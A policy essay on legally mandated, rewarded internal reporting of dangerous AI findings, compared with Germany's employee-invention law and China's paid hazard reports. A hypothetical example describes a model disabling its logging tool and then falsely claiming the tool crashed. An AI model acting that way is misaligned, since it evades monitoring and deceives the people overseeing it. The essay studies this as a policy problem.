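# Mandatory internal reporting with rewards as a way to surface dangerous findings inside AI labs

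## What the proposal is and why it is made for AI labs

Mandatory internal reporting with rewards legally requires people who work for an organisation to tell it about dangers they discover, and gives them a benefit for doing so. Governments have tried parts of this arrangement, separately or together, in fields including inventions, factory safety, aviation and banking. In artificial intelligence, the rule would require staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report dangerous findings. A dangerous finding is evidence that a model has a hazardous capability, behaves against its makers' intentions, or has escaped a safeguard.

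Dangerous findings come in two kinds. A capability finding is about what a model can do, such as writing working attack code. An alignment finding is about what a model tends to do unasked or against instructions, such as switching off the tool that monitors it.

### Why outsiders depend on staff

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the internal versions differ. Developers often use "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. User complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage also provide evidence about released products, but internal use produces no such evidence. Regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems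 exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper point out that at American nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

Much of what happens inside AI labs is not public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited sources at both companies who spoke of unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Two months earlier, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Even so, with hundreds of thousands of test runs, a company can have evidence of a danger in its logs that nobody with authority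 has recognised as a warning, so someone close to the work has to notice which episode is serious.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what companies could publish, from benchmark scores to the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. They also explain that companies are reluctant to disclose such information because it can tip off competitors about a new model, attract regulators, or show an adversary how to get round a safeguard. American law does little to overcome that reluctance. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to make it public, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026) in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Disclosure is also limited to what management knows, even when a company is candid.

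### Two invented examples

Suppose an engineer uses an unreleased model to track down a fault in the company's network software. The model finds the fault and then, because she phrased the request loosely, writes a working method for breaking into a widely used brand of router. A month earlier, the company's formal tests had put the model well below that level. She may not report this capability finding, because testing models is someone else's job, she has the fix she wanted, and she assumes the security evaluators already know. If she only mentions it to one of them over lunch, the evaluators may rerun their standard test, get the same score as before and drop the matter, since nobody kept the wording of her request.

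Suppose a researcher is reading transcripts from a model that cleans up old code overnight. In 3 of 400 sessions, the model switched off a logging tool before starting, then wrote in its summary that the tool had crashed. The researcher reports this to his manager, who has a launch in five weeks and tells the executives about "occasional errors in tool use". Another team has seen a related model do the same to a different tool and has filed it as a bug. Neither team knows what the other saw, so nobody learns that the behaviour recurs across models. Knowing that would have led the lab to treat it as an alignment finding worth delaying the launch for, rather than as an oddity.

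Most of what goes wrong in these stories is ordinary workplace behavior. Nobody has witnessed a crime, and neither the engineer nor the researcher would think of calling a regulator.

### The duty, the recipient and the reward

The model has three parts: a legal duty on the individual, a recipient inside the company, and a reward.

The duty to report penalises silence, perhaps with a fine or a disciplinary sanction. It also establishes who must report, so the engineer with the router can no longer leave the matter to the evaluators. The threshold for reporting is hard to set. A law can tell a factory worker to report a missing guard rail, but deciding whether three odd sessions in 400 amount to a danger takes judgement, and a penalty for misjudging it would frighten careful people as well as careless ones.

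The recipient might be a safety officer or a committee of the board. In the logging case, this choice largely determines the outcome, because the person who received the report had a launch date to protect. A recipient who collects reports from every team could also have matched the two observations. Security is another reason to keep the first report internal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting public disclosure too broadly could spread details that help others reproduce a dangerous capability. An internal recipient can read the raw transcripts without that risk.

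The reward is money or another benefit, such as shares or promotion, for a report that proves sound. Existing American programmes that reward reports to regulators mostly take the money from the wrongdoer's fine. A dangerous finding often involves no breach of law and therefore no fine, so the reward needs another source, most obviously the employer. It is also hard to decide who should be eligible. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest that auditors, who already have reasons to uncover wrongdoing, should perhaps not qualify for rewards on the same terms as everyone else. Paying bounties to AI company employees whose whole job is to make models misbehave would raise the same question, since they already receive a salary for that work.

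### What the model is not

This arrangement differs from whistleblower protection, which forbids an employer to punish someone for reporting. According to LawAI, a punished employee's usual remedy is to sue or complain to an agency, which may win them compensation or their old job back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts such protection among the key instruments for making AI companies more transparent. But it leaves the decision to report entirely to the employee, and its coverage has gaps. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after tests show that it can help someone make a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower statute would protect an employee who warned the government only if the release broke some law, although the state has since covered catastrophic AI risks separately. *Congress Can Get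 AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) favours a pending federal bill that would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. That would help an employee who is afraid to speak, but it would do little for the engineer with the router, who is not afraid and has moved on to her next task.

Two other policies overlap with the model. External reward programs pay people who take information to a regulator. Incident-reporting laws require the company itself to report incidents, and Kwon and Casper give the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

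| Policy | Who must act | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains | What silence costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory internal reporting with rewards | Each worker who sees a dangerous finding | A safety officer, board committee or other recipient inside the company | Money or another benefit if the report proves sound | A penalty for the individual |
| Whistleblower protection | The employer, which must not retaliate; nobody has to report | Whoever the statute names: often an agency, sometimes a manager | A remedy after retaliation | Nothing |
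| Rewards for external reports | Nobody | A regulator | Typically a share of the fine, 10–30% in the US securities programme | Only the missed chance of a reward |
| A company's duty to report incidents | The company | A government agency | Nothing | A penalty for the company, none for the individual |

A legislature could adopt all four together.

### The reporter's decision

A simple inequality helps in comparing these policies. A person reports when

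(chance the report is accepted × reward) + moral satisfaction + (chance silence is discovered × penalty)

is greater than

(chance of retaliation × loss from it) + effort and social cost.

Economists have built formal models with similar elements. In *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (Givati 2016), reporters suffer personally for coming forward, and payment may attract false reports. In *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki 2018), the employee suffers a private loss, something like guilt, when the company does harm that a report could have prevented.

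In practice, that sense of guilt or virtue seems to motivate much of the reporting. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found a moral motive in at least 87% of them. The sample leans heavily towards famous people whose reports succeeded, and only four of the 30 used a formal route that could have paid them, so the figure is weak evidence of how people behave when money is on offer. Heyes and Kapur showed in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* that the best policy depends on which motive one attributes to reporters. Any reward scheme risks crowding out, in which offering money for an act weakens the moral motive for it. If that happens, raising the reward shrinks the moral term. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on crowding out as conflicting but still favour paying.

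The chance of acceptance appears in the inequality only as a multiplier on the reward, which understates it. Iwasaki's employee escapes the guilt only if the report actually prevents the harm, so someone who expects the recipient to do nothing loses the money and most of the moral satisfaction as well. Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in 40–83% of Beri and Baker's cases. (The range is wide because the record was often silent, and the upper figure counts every unclear case as a yes.)

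Between 57% and 67% of the same whistleblowers suffered retaliation. At an AI company, the financial loss can be very large. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) treats ostracism by colleagues and poorer job prospects as the main harms whistleblowers face, and Beri and Baker expect these harms to be severe in AI because the field is so tight-knit.

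An internal report at least takes less effort. Iwasaki argues that a compliance department will look into a suspicion that a regulator would set aside for lack of evidence, and that this helps explain why people tend to report internally first. He cites 22 American pharmaceutical employees who later sued on the government's behalf, 18 of whom had first reported internally. In Beri and Baker's more varied sample, only half had. Both samples include only people who eventually spoke publicly or to an authority, so they leave out anyone whose company fixed the problem and anyone who kept quiet.

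Suppose a researcher has $2 million in shares, sees a 5% chance of losing them in retaliation for reporting, and values the effort and awkwardness of reporting at $10,000. Reporting then has an expected cost of $110,000. A $50,000 reward with an even chance of acceptance offsets $25,000 of that, and a $50,000 penalty for not reporting, with a 10% chance of discovery, offsets another $5,000. The researcher would still have to value a clear conscience at more than $80,000 to report. Cutting the chance of retaliation from 5% to 2% lowers the expected cost by $60,000, twice as much as the reward and penalty offset together. For the engineer with the router, a small reward or a mild penalty would be enough, because nobody will punish her and reporting takes her only an hour of writing.

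Each policy addresses a different part of the problem. Whistleblower protection makes retaliation less likely and, through its remedies, reduces the loss it causes. External rewards increase the payoff from reporting, but only for people willing to report outside the company. A company's duty to report incidents doesn't directly change anything for the employee. It may make managers more willing to hear about problems, or less willing, since a company that knows about an incident has a deadline to meet. Mandatory internal reporting with rewards adds a penalty for silence and a payment for reporting. Reporting may also strain relations with colleagues less, because employees can tell them that the law required it.

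The inequality leaves out the time the recipient spends on reports. Staff who are penalized for silence but not for worthless reports have good reason to report everything, including trivial or doubtful matters. This defensive reporting could make the three sessions in 400 hard to find among thousands of harmless ones.

### The employer's position

Acting on a dangerous finding usually takes the employer's money or time. The router discovery requires new tests and extra safeguards, and the logging discovery may mean missing the launch. Under this model, the same employer receives the report, judges whether it is sound and pays the reward. In the inequality, the employer largely controls the chance of acceptance and the chance of retaliation, as well as the size of the reward unless the law fixes a scale. The legislature sets the penalty for silence, which was the weakest term in the worked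 example.

Iwasaki's model makes this worry more precise. It makes the generous assumption that nobody can corrupt the internal compliance department. Even then, when employees have too little reason to go to a regulator, the company faces no credible threat and commits the offence whether or not anyone reports internally. Employees foresee this and mostly stay silent. The model covers crimes, which a regulator can punish. When a dangerous finding breaks no law, the regulator has even less to threaten the company with.

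Managers can also protect themselves by making sure that staff know less. In a theoretical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, which the McCombs School of Business describes in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, managers stop sharing information about defects with the workers who could have fixed them once rewards for outside reports grow too large. Zheng illustrates the effect of restricting information with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder controlled access to facts about its faulty devices so tightly that employees struggled to piece the problem together. An internal report that goes over a manager's head threatens that manager less than a call to a regulator would, but it creates a similar temptation to withhold information, and AI companies already have legitimate security reasons for keeping teams apart.

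Charnock and colleagues argue that developers benefit from finding a worrying use of a model early, because they can deal with the risk before it leads to an accident or an enforcement action. Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", while employees at the frontier companies told her they feared that executives would put profit first. Both could be true of the same company at different times. Heeding a warning delays a product immediately, while the benefit is preventing an accident that would have harmed many people outside the company.

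The fields that have tried reporting duties and rewards differ a good deal in how a report affects the employer. Reporting an invention gives the employer an asset, while reporting a hazard or a fraud creates an expense. Whether a hazard or fraud report gets a fair hearing may then depend on how much say anyone other than the employer has over what counts as a sound report and what reward it earns.

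## The German Employee Inventions Act: a duty to report and a right to be paid

Germany's *Employee Inventions Act* (1957), which the German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA) publishes in English, requires employees to report any patentable invention they make at work. An employer who takes over the invention must pay the employee for it. The Act combines mandatory internal reporting with payment, though it concerns inventions rather than dangers.

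The payment settles a conflict between German employment law, which gives an employer the results of its staff's work, and patent law, which gives an invention to the person who made it. Harhoff and Hoisl (2006), in *Institutionalized Incentives for Ingenuity*, trace the compromise to a 1920 collective agreement for chemists and a wartime decree of 1942, which already contained the duty to report, a deadline for the employer to claim the invention and a right to reasonable pay. Few countries go as far. American employment contracts typically require staff to disclose inventions and hand over the rights, but the law doesn't entitle them to extra money. Danish law requires staff to report inventions but treats the inventor's ordinary salary as sufficient reward.

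### From report to claim

Section 5 requires the employee to report the invention immediately, in a separate document marked as an invention report. An email is enough, according to Bardehle's *Employee Inventions Law* (2018), a brochure from a German patent law firm. The report must describe the technical problem, the solution and how the employee arrived at it, with any notes the employer needs to understand it. It must also list the instructions the employee received, the company knowledge they drew on, and what each colleague contributed. The employer must confirm the date of receipt, and several deadlines then apply.

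| Step | Time limit | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Employer asks for missing details | 2 months | The report counts as complete |
| Employer releases the invention to the employee | 4 months after a proper report | The employer owns the invention and owes payment |
| Employer fixes the payment, if the two sides have not agreed on one | 3 months after the grant of the patent | The employee can go to arbitration |
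| Employee objects to the amount | 2 months | The amount binds both sides |
| Either side objects to the arbitration board's proposal | 1 month | The proposal becomes a binding contract |

Under most of these deadlines, silence counts as consent. Before a reform in 2009, an employer that let the four months pass lost the invention to the employee. Now the employer acquires the invention and owes the employee payment for it. Bardehle regards the change as good for companies, which no longer lose inventions because they don't know the law. Under both the old rule and the new one, ignoring a report has legal consequences for the employer.

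An employer that claims an invention must also apply for a German patent without delay. If it still hasn't applied by the end of an extra period set by the employee, the employee may file in the employer's name and at the employer's expense. A company with good reason to keep the invention secret can skip the patent, but it must first acknowledge that the invention is patentable or ask the arbitration board to help settle that question.

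Section 22 prevents companies from removing these rights in an employment contract. The two sides can agree on terms that are worse for the employee only after the employee has reported the invention, and section 23 voids any deal that is manifestly unfair.

The arbitration board sits at the patent office and charges nothing. The DPMA's *Arbitration boards at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office* explains that the board usually consists of a permanent chair qualified to be a judge and two patent examiners, whom the office picks for each case because they know the technology. The board hears both sides and proposes a settlement. If either side objects, they can go to court, though few do.

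The pressure to report an invention comes from the property rules, since Section 5 sets no fine for keeping quiet. A secret sale does not defeat the employer's claim to the invention, and the inventor gets no inventor's pay for an invention the employer never hears about, so an employee who stays silent usually loses money. Someone who keeps quiet about a dangerous finding loses nothing unless a law penalizes the silence.

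### How the payment is worked out

Section 9 entitles the employee to "reasonable compensation", which depends on the invention's commercial usefulness, the employee's duties and position, and the company's own contribution. Guidelines that the labour ministry issued in 1959 turn this into a calculation:

payment = value of the invention × the employee's share factor.

Harhoff and Hoisl list three ways to value an invention: the licence fee an outsider would charge for a comparable invention, the extra profit or saving it brings the employer, or the price the employer would have paid an independent inventor for it. The licence fee is the usual choice.

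The share factor is a percentage based on a points score. Bardehle explains that an employee gets 1 to 6 points for finding the problem unprompted, and 1 to 6 for solving it without company resources or the standard ideas of the profession. The employee's position adds another 1 to 8 points, from 1 for the head of a large firm's research department to 8 for an unskilled worker. In Bardehle's example, a chemist who suggests an improvement outside her own area scores 17 points, which gives a share factor of 72%. Typical share factors are around 20–25%.

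Suppose a patented valve brings in €10 million of sales, a comparable licence would cost 2% of sales, and each inventor has a share factor of 15%. The invention is worth €200,000, and 15% of that is €30,000. Three inventors who contributed equally would receive €10,000 each.

The share factor is one answer to the problem of paying people for finding what they are employed to find, because it reduces their payment without eliminating it. A professional tester at an AI company would score low on all three counts. The engineer who stumbled on a method for breaking into routers would score higher, at least on the first, because nobody had asked her to look.

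Inventors and employers can dispute every input to the payment calculation. Rabe (2025), who chairs the arbitration board, describes a case that came before it in *Bericht aus der Schiedsstelle nach dem Gesetz über Arbeitnehmererfindungen*. In 2001 a company bought out an inventor's claim for DM 98,963 (€50,599). The sum was based on an assumed seven years of sales at the most recent level, a 5% licence rate and a 25% share factor. The company went on using the invention until the patent expired in 2017, by which time sales had reached €65.9 million. The inventor applied the old percentages to the new total and asked for another €773,302.

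The board kept the 5% rate but reduced it for high sales volumes, as the guidelines provide, which lowered the value from about €3.3 million to €1.3 million. It also set the share factor at 7%, so proper pay came to about €91,000. The lump sum was worth €65,186 in 2019 money, 29% less, and the board did not think the gap was wide enough to reopen the deal.

### What inventors receive and what they think of it

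Harhoff and Hoisl surveyed inventors to find out how the Act worked in practice. They selected 10,500 European patents from the mid-1990s with inventors living in Germany, oversampling patents that others had cited or challenged, and wrote to one inventor for each. About 3,350 (32%) replied. For the 1,983 employees who gave complete answers, they compared pay for their inventions with salary.

On average, inventors had received 1.8% of a year's gross salary for the patent in question and about 8% for all their patents together. For the single patent, 78% received at most 1% of salary, while 18 people earned more than a year's salary from all their patents. Payments rose slowly with the patent's value, from an average of 0.7% of salary for inventors who valued their patent below €30,000 to 4% for those who valued it above €10 million. Inventors with fewer co-inventors received more relative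 to their salaries, as did those with less formal education, probably because they held more junior posts. Industry and company size made no measurable difference, which suggests that employers apply the rules fairly consistently.

Of the 1,546 inventors who commented on the Act's effect on motivation, 59.5% were favourable, 28.3% unfavourable and 12.2% neutral. The favourable group most often mentioned money (57%), well ahead of clear legal rules (18%) and recognition (17%). The critics most often complained that the payment was too small (34%) or that the calculation was opaque and too much under the employer's influence (32%). These are the opinions of people who stood to receive the money, and Harhoff and Hoisl had no comparison group of inventors who negotiated their bonuses individually. The survey shows that the payments are real and mostly welcome, but it is much weaker evidence that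 they cause anyone to invent or report more.

Invention reports also give people a chance to claim credit they have not earned. Harhoff and Hoisl cite a 1992 study by Staudt and colleagues in which 27.9% of inventors complained that reports named superiors because of their rank. In their own survey the figure was 1.8%, and they conclude that earlier writers may have considerably overstated the problem. But the 1.8% means that about eight of the 437 critics raised the matter when giving their views on the law. Harhoff and Hoisl acknowledge that inventors may add a boss's name to win support for a patent application, and an inventor who did so might not see it as a fault in the law. Neither figure measures how often reports name superiors because of their rank.

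About 2% of the critics said inventors also gamed the system by obstructing colleagues' later inventions, because a replacement would have ended their own payments.

### Whether employees report what they invent

The survey cannot show whether employees comply with the duty to report, because it covered only patented inventions. The federal government told parliament that nobody collects figures on the number of employee inventions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Forschung, Entwicklung und Innovation in Deutschland*, 2026).

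Researchers have looked at the number of disputes instead. The arbitration board received fewer than 100 requests a year from 2000 to 2002, when the Act applied to at least 300,000 patents. Harhoff and Hoisl report that Manly took the small number of disputes as a sign that the law worked well, whereas Giummo argued that employees would not risk their careers by starting a legal dispute with their employer. Some inventors in Harhoff and Hoisl's survey gave that reason for not contesting an award. Ignorance may also play a part, since a 1996 survey of 116 inventors by Leptien found that 13% were poorly informed about the Act.

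The arbitration board's caseload has since shrunk further. The DPMA counted 56 requests in 2025 and between 52 and 60 in each of the four years before, against about 42,000 domestic patent applications in 2025. Giummo's reading seems the safer one to apply to AI companies, where staff have more to lose. Most of these disputes are about money or ownership, so we can't tell from the low caseload whether inventors report everything or keep their best ideas for a future start-up.

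Germany's 2002 reform of the rules on university inventions comes closer to a test. Until then, German academics did not have to report their inventions to their universities. *Efficient Compensation for Employees' Inventions*, an economic analysis of German reform plans, describes how the reform let universities claim the inventions in return for giving the inventor a 30% share. In Germany and in European countries with similar reforms, universities came to own more patents, but the total number of patents did not rise and the number of spin-off companies tended to fall, according to the Deutscher Bundestag document.

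The duty seems to have redirected inventions that academics would have patented anyway, though the government warns that other changes in the research system make the effect hard to isolate. The reform is also hard to use as evidence about rewards, because it added a duty while cutting the payoff for academics, who had been free to keep everything and now received 30%.

### How employers resist

Companies cannot contract out of the Act in advance, so their resistance is mainly over the timing and calculation of payments. Brockhoff, whom Harhoff and Hoisl cite, argued that large firms organised into profit centres want to postpone payment, and found that they usually pay at intervals of two or three years. A reward that arrives years after the report is a weak incentive to make one. In the survey, 15% of the critics complained of late or missing payments.

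Once an employee has reported an invention, many companies offer a lump sum in exchange for the right to further pay. These buy-outs often also release the company from its duties to apply for a patent and to keep the inventor informed. Companies have legitimate reasons to offer them, since working out one invention's share of a complex product every year is expensive and can lead to disputes. But the employee is negotiating with their own employer and usually knows less than the company about future sales.

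Other opponents want to change the law. In 1997 Brockhoff proposed replacing the statutory scheme with individual negotiation. More recently, the German chemical industry association registered a campaign for reform (Lobbyregister, *Reform des Arbeitnehmererfinderrechts*, 2025) and sent a position paper to three federal ministries. A year later the government told parliament that the payment rules were balanced and that neither the Act nor the 1959 guidelines needed changing.

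Japan's experience shows that an open-ended reward tied to an invention's value can produce an award large enough for employers to seek a change in the law, even if hardly anyone ever receives that much. Japanese patent law entitled employees to reasonable pay for inventions they assigned to their employer. In January 2004 a court awarded $188.7 million to Shuji Nakamura, who had developed blue light-emitting diodes at the company Nichia. They settled a year later for less than a twentieth of that. Japan amended the law in 2004 and again in 2015. Courts now give weight to pay rules that a company has drawn up in proper consultation with its staff, and a company can arrange to own inventions from the outset.

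### A finding without a price

These rules assume that the invention is worth something to the employer. A dangerous finding has no market value, so all three German methods for valuing an invention fail. Nobody charges a licence fee for the discovery that a model switches off its logging tool. The discovery brings in no sales, and it may cause the employer an immediate loss by delaying a product. There is also no independent seller's price to copy.

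One could instead try to value the harm avoided. Suppose the router method could have caused €1 billion of damage. If the chance of someone extracting and using it was 1 in 1,000, the finding was worth €1 million, and a 15% share factor gives the engineer €150,000. If the chance was 1 in a million, she gets €150. Nobody could say with confidence which figure is nearer the truth. Most of the damage would have fallen on people outside the company, so the employer would have good reason to argue for the lower figure.

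Under the Act, employees' rights to pay weaken as the employer's commercial advantage disappears. Employees can claim statutory pay for an unpatentable technical improvement only if it gives the employer an advantage similar to a patent's and the employer uses it. Section 20 leaves all other suggestions to collective agreements and workplace bargaining. The Act covers inventions that a company keeps secret, and Rabe lists a reserve value for patents held in stock, but in both cases the employer has something it could exploit. A warning that a model is dangerous would not qualify for statutory pay.

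Inventions also have the advantage that people outside the company can assess them. Section 2 defines inventions as those eligible for a patent or a utility model, a simpler registered right. When the employer applies for a patent, patent examiners decide whether the invention meets the standard, so the employer has limited room to call a good invention worthless. No comparable office decides whether a finding such as three odd sessions in 400 amounts to a real danger.

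A fixed payment avoids the need for a valuation. *Efficient Compensation for Employees' Inventions* favors one even for ordinary inventions. In its model, negotiating pay after an invention is made gives both sides poor incentives, and the efficient reward is a single lump sum set beforehand. AI labs could similarly set a fixed payment for each type of finding, much as Chinese firms pay small fixed sums for reported hazards. However, a flat sum pays as much for a marginal report as for an excellent one. German inventors have little reason to flood their employers with trivial ideas, because such ideas earn almost nothing.

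### What would carry over

The reporting procedure depends much less on market value than the payment does. A form modelled on section 5 would have helped in both of the hypothetical AI cases. The engineer would have had to attach the exact wording of her request, which the evaluators needed to reproduce the result. The recipient would have received the researcher's full transcripts rather than his manager's summary, which mentioned only "occasional errors in tool use". The employer's duties to confirm receipt and to help complete an inadequate report would help staff who have noticed something odd but cannot yet explain it.

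The deadlines would have to be much shorter than four months. That is a reasonable time for deciding whether to patent a valve, but the researcher's manager had a launch in five weeks.

Deemed acceptance needs more adaptation. A German employer that stays silent acquires the invention and owes the employee payment for it. An AI company's silence would have to oblige it to act, so the law could treat the finding as sound, make the reward payable and require the company to investigate. The pre-2009 rule suggests an alternative. An invention that the employer failed to claim belonged to the employee, who could take it elsewhere. Similarly, the law could allow an employee to take a finding that the company ignored to a regulator. The employee's power to file a patent application at the employer's expense could also have a counterpart, a right to have someone run the missing test at the company's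 expense.

The ban on contracting out of the rules would also carry over, but it would need to be stricter for dangers than for inventions. After an invention is reported, a German employer may pay the inventor to waive the employer's duty to seek a patent, and only the inventor is likely to lose out. If an AI company could pay a researcher to waive its duty to investigate, people outside the company would bear the risk. Any buy-out would therefore have to be limited to the researcher's reward, leaving the duty to investigate in place.

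An outside arbiter with one legal and two technical members seems well suited to deciding whether a finding is sound, and the Act's secrecy rules, which bind anyone who learns of an invention through the procedure, would help to contain hazardous details. The German board's main weakness is that it cannot impose its proposals. Of the 48 cases it closed in 2025, eight ended because one side refused to take part, and the parties accepted only about 65% of its proposals. If arbitration over an invention fails, a court can still award the money years later, but a ruling years after a model's release would come too late to prevent the harm. An arbiter for dangerous findings would therefore need the power to make at least an interim decision binding.

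## China's paid internal hazard reports

China has the closest existing equivalent to a system that requires and rewards internal reports of danger. Chinese workers have a legal duty to tell their employer about hazards, and since 2024 the government has pressed employers to pay for these reports. Employers pay small sums on a scale they set themselves, rather than trying to value each report.

The duty to report hazards predates the payments for doing so. Article 59 of the Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, requires a worker who discovers an accident hazard or another unsafe factor to report it immediately to the safety manager on site or the head of the firm, who must deal with it promptly. The worker doesn't have to judge how serious the hazard is first. It is less clear what happens to a worker who doesn't report. The newer rules on payment only "encourage" workers to report, and they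 penalize firms and managers, so punishing workers who stay silent seems to be left largely to the employer.

### The 2024 opinion

The State Council's Work Safety Committee, which coordinates safety policy across ministries, told firms to set up internal reward schemes in a 2024 opinion, numbered 安委〔2024〕7号. Firms in 14 high-risk sectors, from coal mining and chemicals to fishing boats, had until the end of June 2025 to do so, and all others had until the end of that year, according to Liu (2024) in the newspaper *Legal Daily*. Li Haowen, a department head at the Ministry of Emergency Management, told the paper that the rewards should be real, grow with the size of the hazard, and get as much publicity as possible. Higher levels of government grade lower ones on how well they spread the schemes.

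Local authorities set the detailed rules. Shanghai's housing and construction commission, in *事故隐患内部报告奖励机制实施方案* (2025), told building and gas firms to take reports by phone, email, messaging app or internal system, and post notices listing whom to contact. Agency and temporary workers can report too. The firm must check every report at once and keep a ledger of the hazard, the repair and the payment, and the worker must sign for the payment. Firms pay the rewards from the safety funds that national rules already require them to set aside. They must also tell workers that they may report a major hazard to the government if the firm fails to check or fix it.

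Shanghai enforces this through its annual safety ratings for construction. A builder without a scheme fails automatically, and one whose scheme does nothing in practice cannot get a good grade.

A template for gas suppliers from Beijing's urban management commission, *北京市燃气供应企业建立完善事故隐患内部报告奖励机制参照模板*, adds a requirement for hazards that a firm can't fix immediately. The firm must draw up a plan and regularly update the person who reported the hazard on progress. These updates are an easy way to reassure staff that reports lead to action.

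Most of these documents list many familiar faults, such as missing warning signs and expired gas detectors. In 2025, China's National Energy Administration also asked power companies to give special encouragement to reports of hazards that emerge with new technology, including new kinds of energy storage (*关于推动建立完善电力企业事故隐患内部报告奖励机制的通知*). This is closer to the situation in an AI lab, where staff may find a danger that nobody has listed.

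### The draft regulation

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Emergency Management (应急管理部, 2026) published a draft regulation that would give the schemes a stronger legal basis. It distinguishes ordinary hazards from major ones, which could kill many people or have similarly serious consequences. Ministries write the criteria for major hazards in each industry.

| Article | What the employer must do | Penalty |
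|---|---|---|
| 18 | Report any major hazard it finds to the authorities within 3 days, and report again within 5 days of removing it | For hiding one (article 35): up to 100,000 yuan; if the firm still doesn't comply, a shutdown and 100,000–200,000 yuan, plus 20,000–50,000 for the managers responsible |
| 20 | Set up a reward mechanism for finding and fixing hazards | After an ignored order to comply (article 34): 20,000–50,000 yuan, plus 10,000–30,000 for the managers responsible |
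| 21 | In high-risk industries and firms with over 100 staff, check for major hazards at least every quarter | After an ignored order to comply (article 34): 50,000–100,000 yuan, plus 20,000–50,000 for the managers responsible |

Article 20 gives workers only a weak right to a reward. It covers only those with an outstanding record, and the reward can be "material or spiritual", so a firm could apparently comply by giving a certificate instead of money. The article sets no minimum payment and gives workers no procedure for claiming a reward.

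Under article 38, a firm that finds a major hazard, reports it as required and effectively removes it receives no administrative penalty. The rule addresses an obvious objection to internal reporting, that a firm's records of its own faults could be used as evidence to fine it.

But the employer may fear a shutdown more than a fine. If work can't continue safely during repairs, the authorities must order a temporary shutdown, and they then have ten working days to inspect the site before it reopens. If a plant earns 50,000 yuan a day and the inspectors take all ten days, the wait alone costs 500,000 yuan, two and a half times the largest fine on a firm for hiding a major hazard. A manager who thinks nobody will find out could still save the firm money by saying nothing, unless an accident follows.

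Article 29 may also discourage firms from reporting hazards honestly. If the same type of major hazard appears at one plant three times within 180 days, the article requires an investigation into who was responsible. The draft doesn't specify whether hazards that the firm reported itself count towards the three.

On 21 October, officials said only that the regulation would be issued sometime in the 2026–2030 planning period, according to Yicai's *“十五五”时期将推动出台《生产安全事故隐患排查治理条例》* (2026). Five weeks later, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang approved the draft, according to Xinhua's *李强主持召开国务院常务会议* (2026). Legal Daily Online's 1 December commentary *“向事前预防转型”，时时紧绷安全生产这根弦* (2026) still described the regulation as about to be issued and listed the reward mechanism among its contents. The article numbers and fines given here come from the January draft and may change in the final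 text.

### What the figures can support

The north-eastern province of Liaoning extended the schemes to all its firms in March 2024. By August, 7,529 firms had one. They had fixed 37,305 hazards that staff reported and paid out 1.606 million yuan, according to the provincial official whom Liu quotes. That averages 43 yuan (roughly $6) per hazard and about five hazards per firm, which is few for five months, although a few firms could have had hundreds and many none. The total counts only hazards that firms fixed, so it leaves out any reports they rejected or ignored.

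The Jinan branch of the oil company Sinopec has paid for hazard reports since 2011. Its general manager counted 642 reports between 2021 and August 2024 and said 62 of them had directly averted accidents. The company decided what counted as an averted accident, and nobody can observe whether a worn part would have failed before the next inspection.

Both sets of figures come from people with an interest in the schemes' success, and neither has a control group. Workers already had a duty to report hazards before they were paid for reports, and a refinery worker on patrol who sees a leak will usually mention it without a reward. We can't tell from the figures how many of the 37,305 hazards would have stayed hidden without the money.

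By July 2026, 138,900 firms in the city of Chongqing had a scheme, according to the news site Ifeng's *今年1—7月 重庆已有13.89万家企业建立职工有奖报告机制* (2026). This later figure is even less informative because it counts schemes, not the reports workers made through them.

The staggered introduction would allow a better test, such as comparing accident rates in Liaoning with those in provinces that followed a year later, or comparing high-risk sectors before and after June 2025. Official accident counts would need careful handling, though. According to Ifeng's *江西省应急管理厅发布通告* (2026), Jiangxi province pays informants 30,000 to 60,000 yuan for each death in a concealed accident they reveal, which suggests that officials don't entirely trust the counts.

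The ministry also publishes individual cases to encourage other firms. In the 12 cases in Tang (2025), *应急管理部公布12个生产经营单位事故隐患内部报告奖励案例*, workers received between 500 and 6,000 yuan, with a median of 2,000. One received 2,000 yuan for noticing a wild cat stuck on a food factory's transformer. In a later batch, described in Legal Daily Online's *应急管理部公布9起生产经营单位事故隐患内部报告奖励案例* (2026), a refinery worker in Hubei received 20,000 yuan after hearing an odd noise from a cylinder and shutting the machine down before it could leak hydrogen.

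The usual payment is probably much lower. In the city of Yichun, a pharmaceutical worker who spotted an undersized outlet pipe on a safety valve got 50 yuan, according to Ifeng's *主动上报内部隐患 宜春4名“吹哨人”获奖励* (2026). Two workers at an energy technology firm got 100 yuan each after one noticed a strange smell. The smell came from leaking electrolyte, which then caught fire, and a team leader put the fire out. These sums are much closer to Liaoning's average than the ministry's examples are.

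### Reports and tip-offs

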